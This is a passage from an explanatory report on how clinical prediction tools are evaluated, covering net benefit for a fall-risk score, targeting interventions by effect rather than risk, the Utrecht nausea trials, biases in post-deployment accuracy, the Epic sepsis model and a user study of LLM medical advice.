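Using the score is better than both treating no one and treating everyone only when p is between about 0.9% and 7.6%. It is better than treating no one if 24 is more than 291 × p/(1 − p), which holds when p is below 24/315, or 7.6%. Compared with treating everyone, using the score means 679 fewer people take unnecessary precautions, but it misses 6 who would fall. It is better than treating everyone if 679 × p/(1 − p) is more than 6, which holds when p is above 6/685, or 0.9%.

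These limits are the risks in the flagged and unflagged groups. The score can improve a decision only if staff would act on the risk in one group but not the other. Staff who would act at a 0.5% risk want to protect the unflagged patients too, but would leave them out if they followed the score. Staff who would act only at a 10% risk shouldn't act on a flag at all.

Greater accuracy widens the range. With a sensitivity of 90% and the same specificity, the score would be the best option for values of p from about 0.4% to 8.5%. But the hospital has to choose p before looking at the range, by weighing the harm of a fall against the burden of the precautions. Vickers and colleagues warn that researchers often work backwards, finding the thresholds at which their model does well and then recommending them to clinicians.

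Net benefit also reveals some problems that the AUC does not. Vickers and colleagues cite a prostate cancer model that had a lower net benefit than taking a biopsy from every man at elevated risk, because the model underestimated the risk of cancer. A hospital can also subtract the burden of using the score from its net benefit. If, even with a perfectly accurate score, the hospital would assess at most 500 patients to find one future faller, each assessment counts as a loss of 1/500 of a true positive, and the net benefit at a 3% threshold falls from 0.015 to 0.013.

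An important gap in the measure is that it compares the score only with "treat everyone" and "treat no one", neither of which is usual practice. Suppose that nurses using only their own judgement would flag 21 of the 30 future fallers and 194 of the other patients. At a 3% threshold, their net benefit is 21 − 6 = 15 per 1,000, the same as the score's. The score would therefore look useful to a hospital that left the nurses out of the comparison, even though including them would show no reason to adopt it.

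Net benefit is also easy to misread because it counts future fallers found, not falls prevented. Vickers and colleagues explain that the choice of p accounts for the effect of treatment. In their example, a drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of patients. The drug is worth giving to patients whose risk is 10% or more, because a tenth of 10% is 1%, which matches the risk of the side effect. If the drug cut the risk by a fifth, it would be worth giving at 5% or more.

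The same reasoning applies to falls. If taking precautions for one patient is as burdensome as a 0.6% chance of a fall, and the precautions cut the risk of falling by 20%, then the threshold p is 3%. If they cut it by only 5%, p is 12%, and the hospital would be better off ignoring the score. If they don't reduce the risk at all, no risk is high enough to justify them. A hospital that uses a 3% threshold is therefore assuming that its precautions work, so the net benefit of 0.015 isn't evidence that they do.

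### From flags to falls prevented

To estimate the effect on falls, one has to follow the flagged fallers through to the outcome:

falls prevented = future fallers flagged × share whose care changes × reduction in risk from the changed care

Suppose care changes for 40% of the flagged fallers, and the new care cuts their risk of falling by 20%. The score then prevents 24 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 1.9 falls per 1,000 patients. Falls drop from 30 to about 28, a difference that a trial of ordinary size would easily miss.

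| Version | Calculation | Falls prevented per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Score as it stands | 24 × 40% × 20% | 1.9 |
| Sensitivity raised to 90% | 27 × 40% × 20% | 2.2 |
| Sensitivity raised to 100% | 30 × 40% × 20% | 2.4 |
| Share whose care changes doubled | 24 × 80% × 20% | 3.8 |
| Effect of the care doubled | 24 × 40% × 40% | 3.8 |

A score that flagged every future faller would prevent only half a fall more than the present one. Sensitivity is already 80%, so it can rise by a quarter at most, while the other two factors could increase much more. But a score that flagged only a fifth of future fallers would gain more from better predictions than from improving either of the other factors. Persuading busy staff to change what they do for twice as many patients may also well be harder than improving a model.

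If either of the later factors is close to zero, the accuracy of the score hardly matters. In the Hamburg nursing homes, care seems to have changed for only a very small share of residents. On the Australian wards, staff did much more for their patients, but the extra care seems to have had little effect.

Specificity doesn't appear in the formula, but it affects the work needed to prevent each fall. If staff act on 40% of all flags, they change the care of 126 patients, 116 of whom would not have fallen. That is about 66 patients for each fall prevented, compared with about 35 if specificity were 85%. With fewer false alarms, staff might also act on a larger share of true flags, because they would have more time for each one and more reason to trust it. The factors in the formula are therefore not fully independent.

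The share of patients whose care changes is also easy to overestimate, because some patients who get precautions after a flag would have got them anyway. If a nurse was already watching an unsteady patient, a correct flag doesn't change that patient's care.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data*, break this middle part of the chain into three questions: whether the model's recommendation enters the decision, what the clinician decides, and whether the patient receives the intended care. In the invented hospital, nurses might read 20 of the 24 correct flags, decide to change care for 14 of those patients, and manage to do so for just under 10. A clearer screen might help with the unread flags, but it wouldn't help a patient who needs a low bed when none is free.

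Hospital records often don't show where the losses occur. A patient's chart may show that she got a low bed, but not whether the nurse would have ordered it without the score. If she didn't get one, the nurse may have disagreed with the score or ordered a bed that never came. Yang and colleagues therefore do not count a match between the recommendation and the treatment as proof that the clinician followed the model.

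Outcomes may not be best when clinicians follow every recommendation, because clinicians can correct unsuitable ones. Outcomes also depend on which recommendations clinicians follow, which an overall adherence rate does not show. Suppose that 12 of the 24 flagged fallers are delirious and the precautions do nothing for them, while the other 12 have weak legs and the precautions cut their risk by 40%. The average reduction is still 20%. If nurses change care for a random 40% of the 24, they prevent 1.9 falls on average. If they choose only patients with weak legs, they prevent 3.8, and if they choose only delirious patients, they prevent none. The score's accuracy and the number of flags nurses act on are the same in each case.

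### Why the people at highest risk may not gain the most

A risk score directs care to the people most likely to come to harm, on the often reasonable assumption that they have the most to gain. *Systematic review on the recurrence of postoperative nausea and vomiting* gives the example of a drug that halves everyone's risk of being sick after surgery. The drug lowers an 80% risk by 40 percentage points, so one patient benefits for every 2.5 treated. It lowers a 10% risk by only 5 points, so one patient benefits for every 20 treated. If a treatment reduces everyone's risk by the same proportion, ranking patients by risk also ranks them by benefit.

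The ranking can be wrong when the proportion varies. People may be at high risk for reasons the intervention does not address, like the delirious patients in the example. They may already be getting the help on offer. Or their situation may be so difficult that a small intervention would not change the result, though it would for someone in a better position.

*Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) compared the two kinds of ranking in a field experiment on student aid. American students have to renew their application for federal financial aid every year, and many at the City University of New York's community colleges were missing the June priority deadline. In 2017, the university and ideas42, a behavioural science organisation, sent text and email reminders to a random half of the 25,167 students who had not renewed by February. The other half got only their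 college's usual emails. About 43% of the reminded students filed on time, compared with 37% of the others.

Athey and colleagues then asked which students the university should remind if it could remind only half. They used information such as age, grades and credits earned to predict how likely each student was to file without a reminder. Separately, they estimated how much a reminder would raise that likelihood. Because the reminders had been assigned at random, the difference in filing rates between reminded and unreminded students in any group estimates the effect on that group. The researchers could therefore test any way of choosing students without a new experiment. To keep the test fair, they built each ranking of students on nine-tenths of the data and tested it on the remaining tenth, repeating this until every student had been in a test group.

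| Half of the students who get reminders | Share of the gain from reminding everyone |
|---|---|
| Those least likely to file without one | Less than a third |
| A random half | Half |
| Those with the largest estimated effect | 68% (95% confidence interval 60% to 77%) |
| Those with the largest effect according to a simple model based on their chance of filing | About 75% (67% to 84%) |

Targeting reminders at the students with the highest risk of missing the filing deadline worked less well than choosing students at random. Athey and colleagues think that a reminder is a weak intervention that works best on people who are already close to filing. For example, students who had left college by the time the reminders went out did respond, but less than others. Predicting more accurately who would miss the deadline would probably not have helped, because even more of the reminders would have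 gone to students who were less likely to respond.

The simple model in the last row assumes that a reminder multiplies every student's odds of filing by the same amount:

log(P/(1 − P)) = α(x) + βt

P is the probability of filing, and α(x) depends on the student's characteristics. The reminder adds β, and t is 1 for students who get a reminder and 0 for the rest. Suppose a reminder multiplies the odds of filing by 1.5. A 5% chance of filing then rises to about 7%, a 50% chance to 60%, and a 95% chance to just under 97%. The students in the middle gain the most, and the best policy in this experiment was to remind them first and the students with the lowest chances last.

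This pattern alone would not overturn a ranking of hospital patients by their risk of falling, because nearly all of them have risks far below 50%. In that range, the same proportional reduction in the odds still helps higher-risk patients more. The greater worry is that the highest-risk patients may fall for reasons that the usual precautions don't address.

This is only one experiment, and it tested a cheap, weak intervention. If an adviser had sat down with each student to fill in the form, the students least likely to file might have gained the most. The experiment also measured whether students filed by a non-binding deadline, not whether they received more aid or stayed in college. But Athey and colleagues cite similar results from marketing, where companies that target the customers most likely to leave can do considerably worse than companies that target those most likely to respond.

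Estimating effects is also harder than predicting risks. A hospital or university can predict risk from its ordinary records, but it normally needs an experiment to estimate effects. Even with more than 20,000 students, the individual estimates in New York were noisy, which is why the simple model, which relied on the easier prediction of who would file anyway, did better than the more flexible one. Predictions of risk can therefore be very useful for targeting once an experiment has shown how the effect varies with risk. Before the experiment, starting with the students least likely to file would have been just as plausible as starting with those most likely to.

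### Which link failed in Utrecht?

In the two Utrecht studies of nausea after surgery, patients did no better when anaesthetists saw only the predicted risk, but they did better when the same model also recommended a treatment.

In the first study, Kappen and colleagues randomised anaesthetists rather than patients, because an anaesthetist who saw predictions for only some patients might have become better at judging the risks of the others, which would have made the effect of the predictions harder to detect. The trial ran from March 2006 to December 2007. The analysis excluded anaesthetists who had treated fewer than 50 patients, which left 57 anaesthetists and 11,613 patients. Thirty-one of these anaesthetists saw the predicted risks and 26 did not.

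Patients counted as sick if they had any nausea or vomiting within 24 hours or needed a drug to relieve it. To prevent this, anaesthetists could give up to three drugs, use an intravenous anaesthetic instead of an inhaled one, or do both.

| | Usual care | Risk shown |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive treatments per patient, all patients | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Preventive treatments per patient, highest-risk fifth | 1.0 | 1.4 |
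| Patients who became sick, all patients | 43% | 41% |
| Patients who became sick, highest-risk fifth | 67% | 63% |

The anaesthetists who saw the predicted risks gave more treatment to high-risk patients and slightly less to low-risk ones. On average, they gave only about one extra treatment for every ten patients. The trial's published rate ratio for prescribing is 2.0, but this appears to apply to a hypothetical patient with a predicted risk of 100% rather than to the average patient. The trial found no clear effect on sickness (odds ratio 0.97, 95% confidence interval 0.87 to 1.10).

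Kappen and colleagues could not tell which link had failed, but a rough calculation can narrow it down. They had planned the trial on the assumption that each drug cuts the risk of sickness by a quarter, and that high-risk patients would get more than one extra drug. This would have reduced sickness by about ten percentage points. With the treatment that patients actually received, and the same assumption about the drugs, sickness should have fallen by a little under two points. The trial was not large enough to distinguish such a small effect from zero. (The observed gap of two points is no proof of an effect either, because the patients in the group with predictions had a slightly lower predicted risk to begin with.)

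The small amount of extra treatment can therefore explain the result, even if the model was good enough and the drugs worked as expected. But the figures don't show that the drugs worked. In the highest-risk fifth, the extra treatment should have reduced sickness by about seven points. The observed reduction was about four, with a margin of error that includes both seven and zero.

Kappen and colleagues write that, in retrospect, they could have expected their two studies to produce contrasting results. The planning assumption about extra drugs was weak, and a small pilot that measured only prescribing would probably have shown this.

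### Why the anaesthetists did so little with the risks

After the trial, Kappen, van Loon and colleagues interviewed eight of the anaesthetists and sent a survey to all 57 (*Barriers and facilitators perceived by physicians when using prediction models in practice*, 2016). The interviewees did not consider nausea a major problem. One compared it to feeling sick on a bumpy bus ride. Another, who had not seen the predictions, guessed that perhaps one patient in ten was affected, when the real figure was about four in ten.

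The anaesthetists who had seen the predicted risks said they used them but could not explain how, which fits their habit of deciding by intuition. Several anaesthetists in both groups were reluctant to give certain drugs and could not say why. The model didn't help with this reluctance, because it predicts the chance of nausea and doesn't weigh a drug's benefits against its side effects. An anaesthetist who learns that a patient has a 60% risk still has to decide how many drugs that risk justifies.

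The anaesthetists who had seen the predicted risks expected they would usually follow a recommendation if the screen showed one. Those who had not seen them thought a recommendation would add little. Eight interviews are not much evidence, and people are often wrong about what would change their behaviour. Still, the accounts fit the prescribing data, in which anaesthetists responded to the predictions in the right direction but not by much.

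### The second study

The researchers then added treatment recommendations to the risk predictions. *Impact of adding therapeutic recommendations to risk assessments from a prediction model* (Kappen, Vergouwe and colleagues, 2015) compared periods before and after the department introduced this version, covering 1,483 patients who stayed in hospital after planned surgery. Anaesthetists gave higher-risk patients 0.5 more preventive drugs each (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 0.6). The odds ratio for sickness was 0.60 (0.43 to 0.83) overall and 0.45 (0.28 to 0.72) for high-risk patients.

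If 43% of patients would otherwise have been sick, as in the earlier trial, an odds ratio of 0.60 means that about 31% were. If this result is even roughly right, an AUC of 0.68 was enough for the model to be useful. In that case, low accuracy can't have made it impossible for the first version to help, and the best explanation for the first result is that anaesthetists changed their care too little.

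However, the second result looks too large for the extra drugs alone to explain. If each drug cuts the risk by a quarter, an average of half an extra drug per patient should reduce sickness by about an eighth, from 43% to about 38%. The study estimated a reduction more than twice as large. Its confidence interval includes the smaller effect, so the difference could be due to chance. Something else may also have improved between the two periods. For instance, anaesthetists who had seen the first trial's results might have chosen drugs more carefully as well as giving more of them.

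In the first trial, the tenth of patients at highest risk had already received about half an extra treatment each on average, and they were sick about as often as similar patients under usual care (68% and 69%). Only about 860 of these patients had complete follow-up, so the trial could have missed a real benefit. But the earlier increase in treatment means that the second study can't have succeeded simply because anaesthetists gave high-risk patients more drugs than ever before. The recommendation may have raised treatment for a wider group of patients or prompted better choices of drug, or the before-and-after comparison may have exaggerated the benefit.

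The warnings in the first trial therefore most likely failed at the decision stage, but the two studies don't prove it. A cleaner test would randomise anaesthetists in the same period to see the risk alone, the risk with a recommendation, or neither. A fourth group could simply be advised to give everyone more preventive drugs, without any prediction. If patients did equally well in that group, the benefit of the second version would have come from the extra drugs, not from knowing who was at risk.

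This possibility matters because Kappen and colleagues conclude that a hospital that wants to eliminate nausea would have to use the drugs more freely and recommend them at lower risks. That lowers p in the formula for net benefit, and if p is low enough, the best policy is to treat everyone. If the hospital treated patients at a 5% risk, even the 60-year-old smoker having minor day surgery, whose predicted risk is about 7%, would get the drugs, and the anaesthetist would hardly need the prediction.

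## Why can accuracy measured after deployment mislead?

Once staff act on a tool's predictions, they change the events that would show whether the predictions were right. If a nurse prevents a predicted fall, the hospital's records look the same as after a false alarm. A tool's measured accuracy can therefore drop because the tool is working, and in other cases it can rise because the tool is doing harm.

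### Prevented falls count as errors

In the hypothetical hospital with 1,000 patients, 30 would fall if their care did not change, and the score flags 24 of them. Suppose staff now act on the flags and prevent 12 of those 24 falls.

| | Nobody acts on the score | Staff prevent half of the flagged falls |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who fall | 24 of 315 | 12 of 315 |
| Unflagged patients who fall | 6 of 685 | 6 of 685 |
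| Sensitivity | 80% | 67% |
| Specificity | 70% | 69% |
| Positive predictive value | 7.6% | 3.8% |
| Unflagged patients who don't fall (negative predictive value) | 99.1% | 99.1% |

The score ranks patients exactly as well as before, and 12 fewer people fall, yet three of the four accuracy measures are worse. If the precautions had prevented all 24 falls, measured sensitivity would be zero, because the only remaining falls would be the six the score missed.

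In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated this effect with a published hospital model. They took patients whom the model had flagged but nobody had treated, relabelled some as treated, and erased some of the relabelled patients' bad outcomes. The model's AUC dropped sharply as the simulated treatment became more common and more effective, even though its predictions stayed the same.

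They also derive a correction. In the falls example, it amounts to adding the 12 prevented falls back to the 18 that the hospital recorded:

true sensitivity = 1 − 6/(18 + 12) = 80%

But the hospital has to know how many falls the tool prevented. That number is the tool's benefit, so measuring accuracy after deployment doesn't remove the need to measure the benefit. Ansari and colleagues propose estimating the number from the effect of the treatment and the change in how often clinicians give it. This worked well in their simulations. With real patients, it requires data on every important difference between those who got the treatment and those who didn't, and nobody can be sure of having that.

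Without such an estimate, the hospital's records fit two explanations. The score may find 80% of the patients who would fall without precautions, and the staff may then protect half of those it finds. Or it may find only 67% of the 18 patients who would fall, and the precautions may do nothing.

Duke University's hospitals ran into this problem when they tested a machine-learned fall predictor alongside their older checklist. Nurses took precautions for patients whom either tool flagged. The new tool flagged about 55% of patients and missed 24% of the falls, while the checklist flagged about 75% and missed 12%. *Evaluation of ML-Based Clinical Decision Support Tool to Replace an Existing Tool* (Woo, Alhanti and colleagues, 2020) explains that the researchers could not tell whether flagged patients who didn't fall had been at low risk or had been protected by the precautions. Falls became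 less frequent after the hospitals adjusted the new tool's cut-off, but the researchers could not attribute this drop to the model either.

The same bias may affect ordinary validation studies of fall-risk scales, since most wards try to prevent falls during the study. In *Validation and inter-rater reliability of a three item falls risk screening tool*, Said, Churilov and Shaw (2017) followed 130 patients at an Australian hospital, six of whom fell. The tool had flagged four of the six, a sensitivity of 67%. Nurses were also assessing most of these patients and had instructions to take precautions for those at high risk. The researchers note that this may have lowered the measured sensitivity. If the precautions prevented falls in two other flagged patients, the true sensitivity would be six out of eight, or 75%.

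Fall-risk scales may therefore be somewhat more accurate than their validation studies suggest. But the bias is probably small, because it depends on precautions preventing falls, and the trials on Australian wards found little sign that the usual precautions do.

### Predictions that come true because people act on them

When a treatment is scarce or unpleasant, clinicians may reserve it for patients who are predicted to do well. A prediction that a patient will die soon can then help cause the death.

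*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical example. A cancer centre wants to spare some dying patients the side effects of radiotherapy. It builds a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and stops giving radiotherapy to patients with a poor prognosis. Patients with fast-growing tumours do have a poor prognosis, but their tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has withdrawn the treatment from the patients who benefit most from it.

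With invented numbers, the effect on the AUC looks like this:

| | Slow-growing tumour, alive at six months | Fast-growing tumour, alive at six months | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets radiotherapy | 300 of 500 | 200 of 500 | 0.60 |
| Only patients with slow-growing tumours get it | 300 of 500 | 100 of 500 | 0.71 |

A hundred more people die within six months, yet the model appears to have improved. This is because it predicted worse outcomes for patients with fast-growing tumours, and those patients now do much worse.

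Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a general result for a simple setting with two groups of patients, one treatment, and an outcome that either happens or doesn't. Before deployment, clinicians treated everyone or no one. Afterwards, they treated only the group whose predicted probability of the outcome was above a threshold. The mix of patients stayed the same. The researchers call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC after deployment is at least as high as before, and harmful if either group does worse than under the old policy.

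In this setting, if clinicians favour patients with a good prognosis and the treatment never reduces anyone's chance of a good outcome, the model is always self-fulfilling. It is also harmful if everyone used to get the treatment and the group that loses it was benefiting. The proof doesn't depend on how accurate the model was on historical data, so good results in external validation don't rule out either problem.

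The same change in AUC can be good or bad news, depending on the old policy and the new one:

| Who gets treatment now | Who got it before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | No one | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients likely to have a good outcome | No one | Benefit | Harm |
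| Patients likely to have a good outcome | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |

The fall-risk score belongs in the first row, where a drop in AUC means the precautions are working. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest calling such cases "beneficial self-defeating" and worry that hospitals will abandon useful models because their AUC has dropped.

A second theorem concerns calibration, and at first it sounds perverse. If a model is well calibrated both before and after deployment, it has been useless for treatment decisions. The reason is fairly simple. The model's probabilities describe what happened to patients under the old policy. If they still describe what happens, then either nobody's treatment has changed or it has changed only for patients on whom the treatment has no effect. (The model could still be useful in other ways, such as helping patients to plan.)

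Calibration is more informative than the AUC here because it shows whether patients did better than predicted (fewer falls, for example) or worse (fewer survivors). But this amounts to comparing outcomes before and after deployment, which misleads if the patients or the rest of their care changed in the meantime.

These results show that harmful self-fulfilling models are possible, but not that they are common. The proofs cover only cases where clinicians treated every patient or none before a model was deployed, which was rare in practice. However, when van Amsterdam and colleagues simulated a range of plausible treatment effects, they found harmful models with a rising AUC without making extreme assumptions. In some cases, the AUC rose by more than 0.1.

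### Retraining on the results

Retraining a model on recent data, the obvious remedy for an apparent drop in accuracy, can undo the model's benefit if accuracy dropped because the model helped prevent the outcomes it predicted.

Suppose staff in the falls example take precautions only for patients whose risk is above 5%. The flagged patients start with a risk of 7.6%, and 3.8% of them fall after staff take precautions. A model retrained on these records would put their risk at 3.8%, below the threshold. Staff would stop taking precautions, and more of these patients would fall. The next round of retraining would put their risk above 5% again, and the cycle would repeat. Retraining lowers the estimated risk most for the kinds of patients whom staff protect most reliably.

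Ansari and colleagues warn that telling the model who received precautions can make things worse, because clinicians tend to treat the patients who are in most danger. If nurses give bed alarms to their unsteadiest patients, people with alarms may fall more often than people without them, and an ordinary prediction model would predict a higher risk for patients with alarms. To account for the alarm's effect, the model has to estimate what would happen to the same patient with and without it, which is a much harder problem.

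When a prediction is self-fulfilling, retraining the model makes its original mistake look better supported. In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) imagine a hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. Its model gives a 9% chance to patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, so the hospital stops offering them ECMO, and they die. After five years, the hospital retrains the model on its new records, and their predicted chance of survival drops to 0%. ECMO may have improved a lot during those years, but the records can't show whether it would now save these patients, because none of them received it.

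Researchers call predictions like these performative because making them changes what happens. Balcarcel and colleagues contrast them with weather forecasts, which don't affect the rain. A forecast that oil will cost more next week can make people buy today and push up the price. Perdomo and colleagues, who introduced the term "performative prediction" in 2020, study what happens when an organisation repeatedly retrains and redeploys a model. Van Amsterdam and colleagues describe part of the question as when the model's performance stabilises.

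A model's predictions can stabilize under retraining without leading to good results. The falls model in the example never stabilizes, because each version undoes the conditions that produced it. The ECMO model stabilizes because it predicts that nobody in the group will survive, so nobody gets the treatment and nobody survives, and every later round of retraining produces the same prediction. The model is perfectly accurate for these patients, but some of them may be dying unnecessarily.

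### The Epic sepsis model

Accuracy in use can also mislead because a model's predictions may reflect what clinicians already think. The best-known case is a model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that kills many hospital patients and needs early treatment. Epic Systems, an American company that makes hospital records software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

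Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis, and found an AUC of 0.63. According to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, the model's sensitivity in that study was 33%, meaning it missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, and its positive predictive value was 12%, meaning about seven in eight alerts were false.

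Epic disputed the study, Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Part of the gap came from different definitions of a sepsis case. In the University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis was not wrong but identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be clinically meaningful.

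Even 0.63 may have overstated the model's accuracy. Its inputs included prescriptions for antibiotics, and a doctor who prescribes antibiotics may well suspect an infection already. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) therefore examined the model's performance before clinicians had begun to respond. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) quotes the main figures. The AUC was 0.62 for all predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, excluding predictions made after the first sign that clinicians were planning treatment.

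Jenna Wiens, who worked on the 2024 study, suspects that some of the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion that the patient has sepsis", as Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports. An alert that depends on such data comes when the doctor is already working on the problem.

The antibiotic order is in the record when the model makes its prediction, so this isn't data leakage in the usual sense, where a model gets information from the future. But the order won't be there in the cases where an early warning would help most. The problem isn't limited to sepsis. Yang, Jiao and colleagues cite work on about 42.9 million hospital stays in which models used only administrative data and the care team's activity, with no laboratory results, vital signs or notes. These models did nearly as well as published ones that used the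 full record.

### What changed in the second version

Epic released a new version in 2022. The original was a regression with the same weights at every hospital, whereas the new one combines many small decision trees, and each hospital can tune it on data from its own patients. Epic trained the new version on Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that requires both a suspected infection and failing organs. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, according to Epic, and more than 100 organisations still had the old one.

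*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, depending on the health system, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. When the researchers counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the new version's AUC barely changed, at 0.80 to 0.90. For the patients it correctly flagged, the alert came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first of these orders.

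This is an improvement, and it largely answers the objection that the model only repeats what doctors suspect, though doctors may suspect sepsis for a while before they order anything. False alarms are still a burden. At a cut-off that catches 60% of patients with sepsis, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients have it. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that develops within the next 12 hours.

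The study also measured accuracy while clinicians were using the model, when the bias can favour the model. Researchers counted an infection as suspected if clinicians had taken a culture and given antibiotics. An alert can prompt a doctor to do both, which brings the patient closer to counting as a correct prediction. A patient with sepsis whom both the model and the doctors missed would not count as a case.

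Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the figures, but argue that the effect was limited because the share of patients who met the definition of sepsis did not change when the new version arrived, and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old one. However, the share could have stayed the same if alerts created some cases on paper while early treatment prevented others. The comparison between versions was also slightly uneven, because only the new version was sending alerts while the old one ran silently. Any orders that the alerts prompted would have favoured the new version, though this seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. The study was not designed to show whether fewer patients died.

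### What monitoring can still detect

Hospitals should still monitor accuracy, because models do break. *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time* (Zhou, Chen and Lipton, 2023) cites work in which the AUC of models that predicted death dropped suddenly when a hospital changed its records system in 2008. Successful prevention is unlikely to cause a sudden drop on the day of a software change. Its effect on accuracy should appear after staff begin to use a model and grow as more of them act on it.

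The mix of patients a model sees also changes. Zhou and colleagues mention that the ages of people with COVID-19 shifted throughout the pandemic. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) distinguishes this kind of change from "concept drift", in which similar people start to have different outcomes, for example because of new medical guidelines. A hospital can often spot a change in the mix by watching the model's inputs, without waiting for any outcomes. If the fall-risk score normally flags 32% of patients and one morning flags 15%, someone should check whether the model is still receiving the list of patients' drugs.

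The unflagged patients are the most useful group to watch for errors. In the falls example, six of the 685 unflagged patients fell whether or not staff acted on the flags. If 20 had fallen instead of six, the hospital would know that something was wrong, though not whether the fault lay with the score, the patients or the ward. Ansari and colleagues prove that negative predictive value stays unbiased as long as the model affects care only through its alerts. That condition may not always hold. Oliver worried that staff using fall-risk scales would relax about patients with low scores, in which case the absence of a flag would change care too.

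Some outcomes also take a long time to observe. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests monitoring an earlier outcome as a "canary", for example by checking how well a model of 30-day survival predicts five-day survival. This can reveal a fault sooner, but treatment can alter the early outcome as well as the later one.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues found that American and European regulators' plans for monitoring medical AI concentrated on predictive performance. The researchers want hospitals to track changes in treatment and in patients' outcomes as well. In the radiotherapy example, the AUC would have looked reassuring, but counting the patients who got treatment and those still alive at six months would have revealed the problem.

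## Why can people with an assistant do worse than the assistant alone?

People can do worse with an AI assistant than the assistant does alone because they have to describe the problem to it and then decide which parts of its answer to use. A fall-risk score gets its inputs from a form or a patient's records, so people mainly affect what happens after it produces a result. A chatbot also relies on its user for inputs, and the user may leave out important symptoms if they don't know which ones matter. Most benchmarks include neither step, since the question contains everything the system needs and the system's answer is final.

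People who do worse than the assistant alone may still do much better than they would without it. In a large trial of medical advice, though, people with an assistant did worse than the assistant alone and no better than people without one.

### A trial of medical advice

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, help ordinary people decide what to do about symptoms. It is the largest user study of its kind, according to the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026).

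The researchers recruited 1,298 UK adults online between August and October 2024. Each participant imagined having the symptoms in one of ten scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to a blood clot in the lung, and most went on to a second scenario. For each scenario, they chose between looking after themselves, a routine doctor's appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department and an ambulance. They also named the medical conditions that had led them to that choice.

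Three doctors wrote the scenarios and revised them until all three agreed on the right service. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions each patient could plausibly have. The researchers counted an answer to the second question as correct if it included at least one condition from the combined list.

The researchers randomly assigned 340 participants to OpenAI's GPT-4o, 343 to Meta's Llama 3 and 314 to Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The other 301 were a control group and could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of them used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service (NHS) site. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, 60 times each.

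| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right service |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People with any of the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Control group | 47% | about 43% |

(The control group's 47% comes from The Decoder's *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck*, and the 43% from heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement*.)

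People with a model were much worse at naming relevant conditions than the models alone. They were also worse than the control group, whose odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). The groups did not differ significantly in choosing a service, and all of them tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

The drop from 95% to about 34% was in identifying relevant conditions, which matters less than choosing where to seek care. Someone with a clot in the lung who goes to hospital can get the right treatment without suspecting a clot. The models alone chose the right place to seek care only 56% of the time on average, so even a participant who followed them perfectly would often have chosen the wrong service. The gap between the models and their users was also much smaller on this question, and for Llama 3 it could have been due to chance.

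The scoring may also exaggerate the gap on conditions, because it didn't penalize wrong guesses and a longer list was more likely to include a match. Participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average, and the models probably listed more. This can't explain why the control group did better than the people with models, because both groups were scored the same way.

Bean and colleagues did not test why the control group did better. One possibility is that a health website lists all the main symptoms of a condition together, so a reader may recognise one they would not have thought to type into a chatbot.

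The participants were not ill, and someone in pain might describe their symptoms more carefully, but the control group was only imagining its symptoms too. GPT-4o had not helped the people who used it, yet after the study they were more willing than the control group to recommend language models for medical questions, so a satisfaction survey would have been misleading about the benefit.

### Where the conversations went wrong

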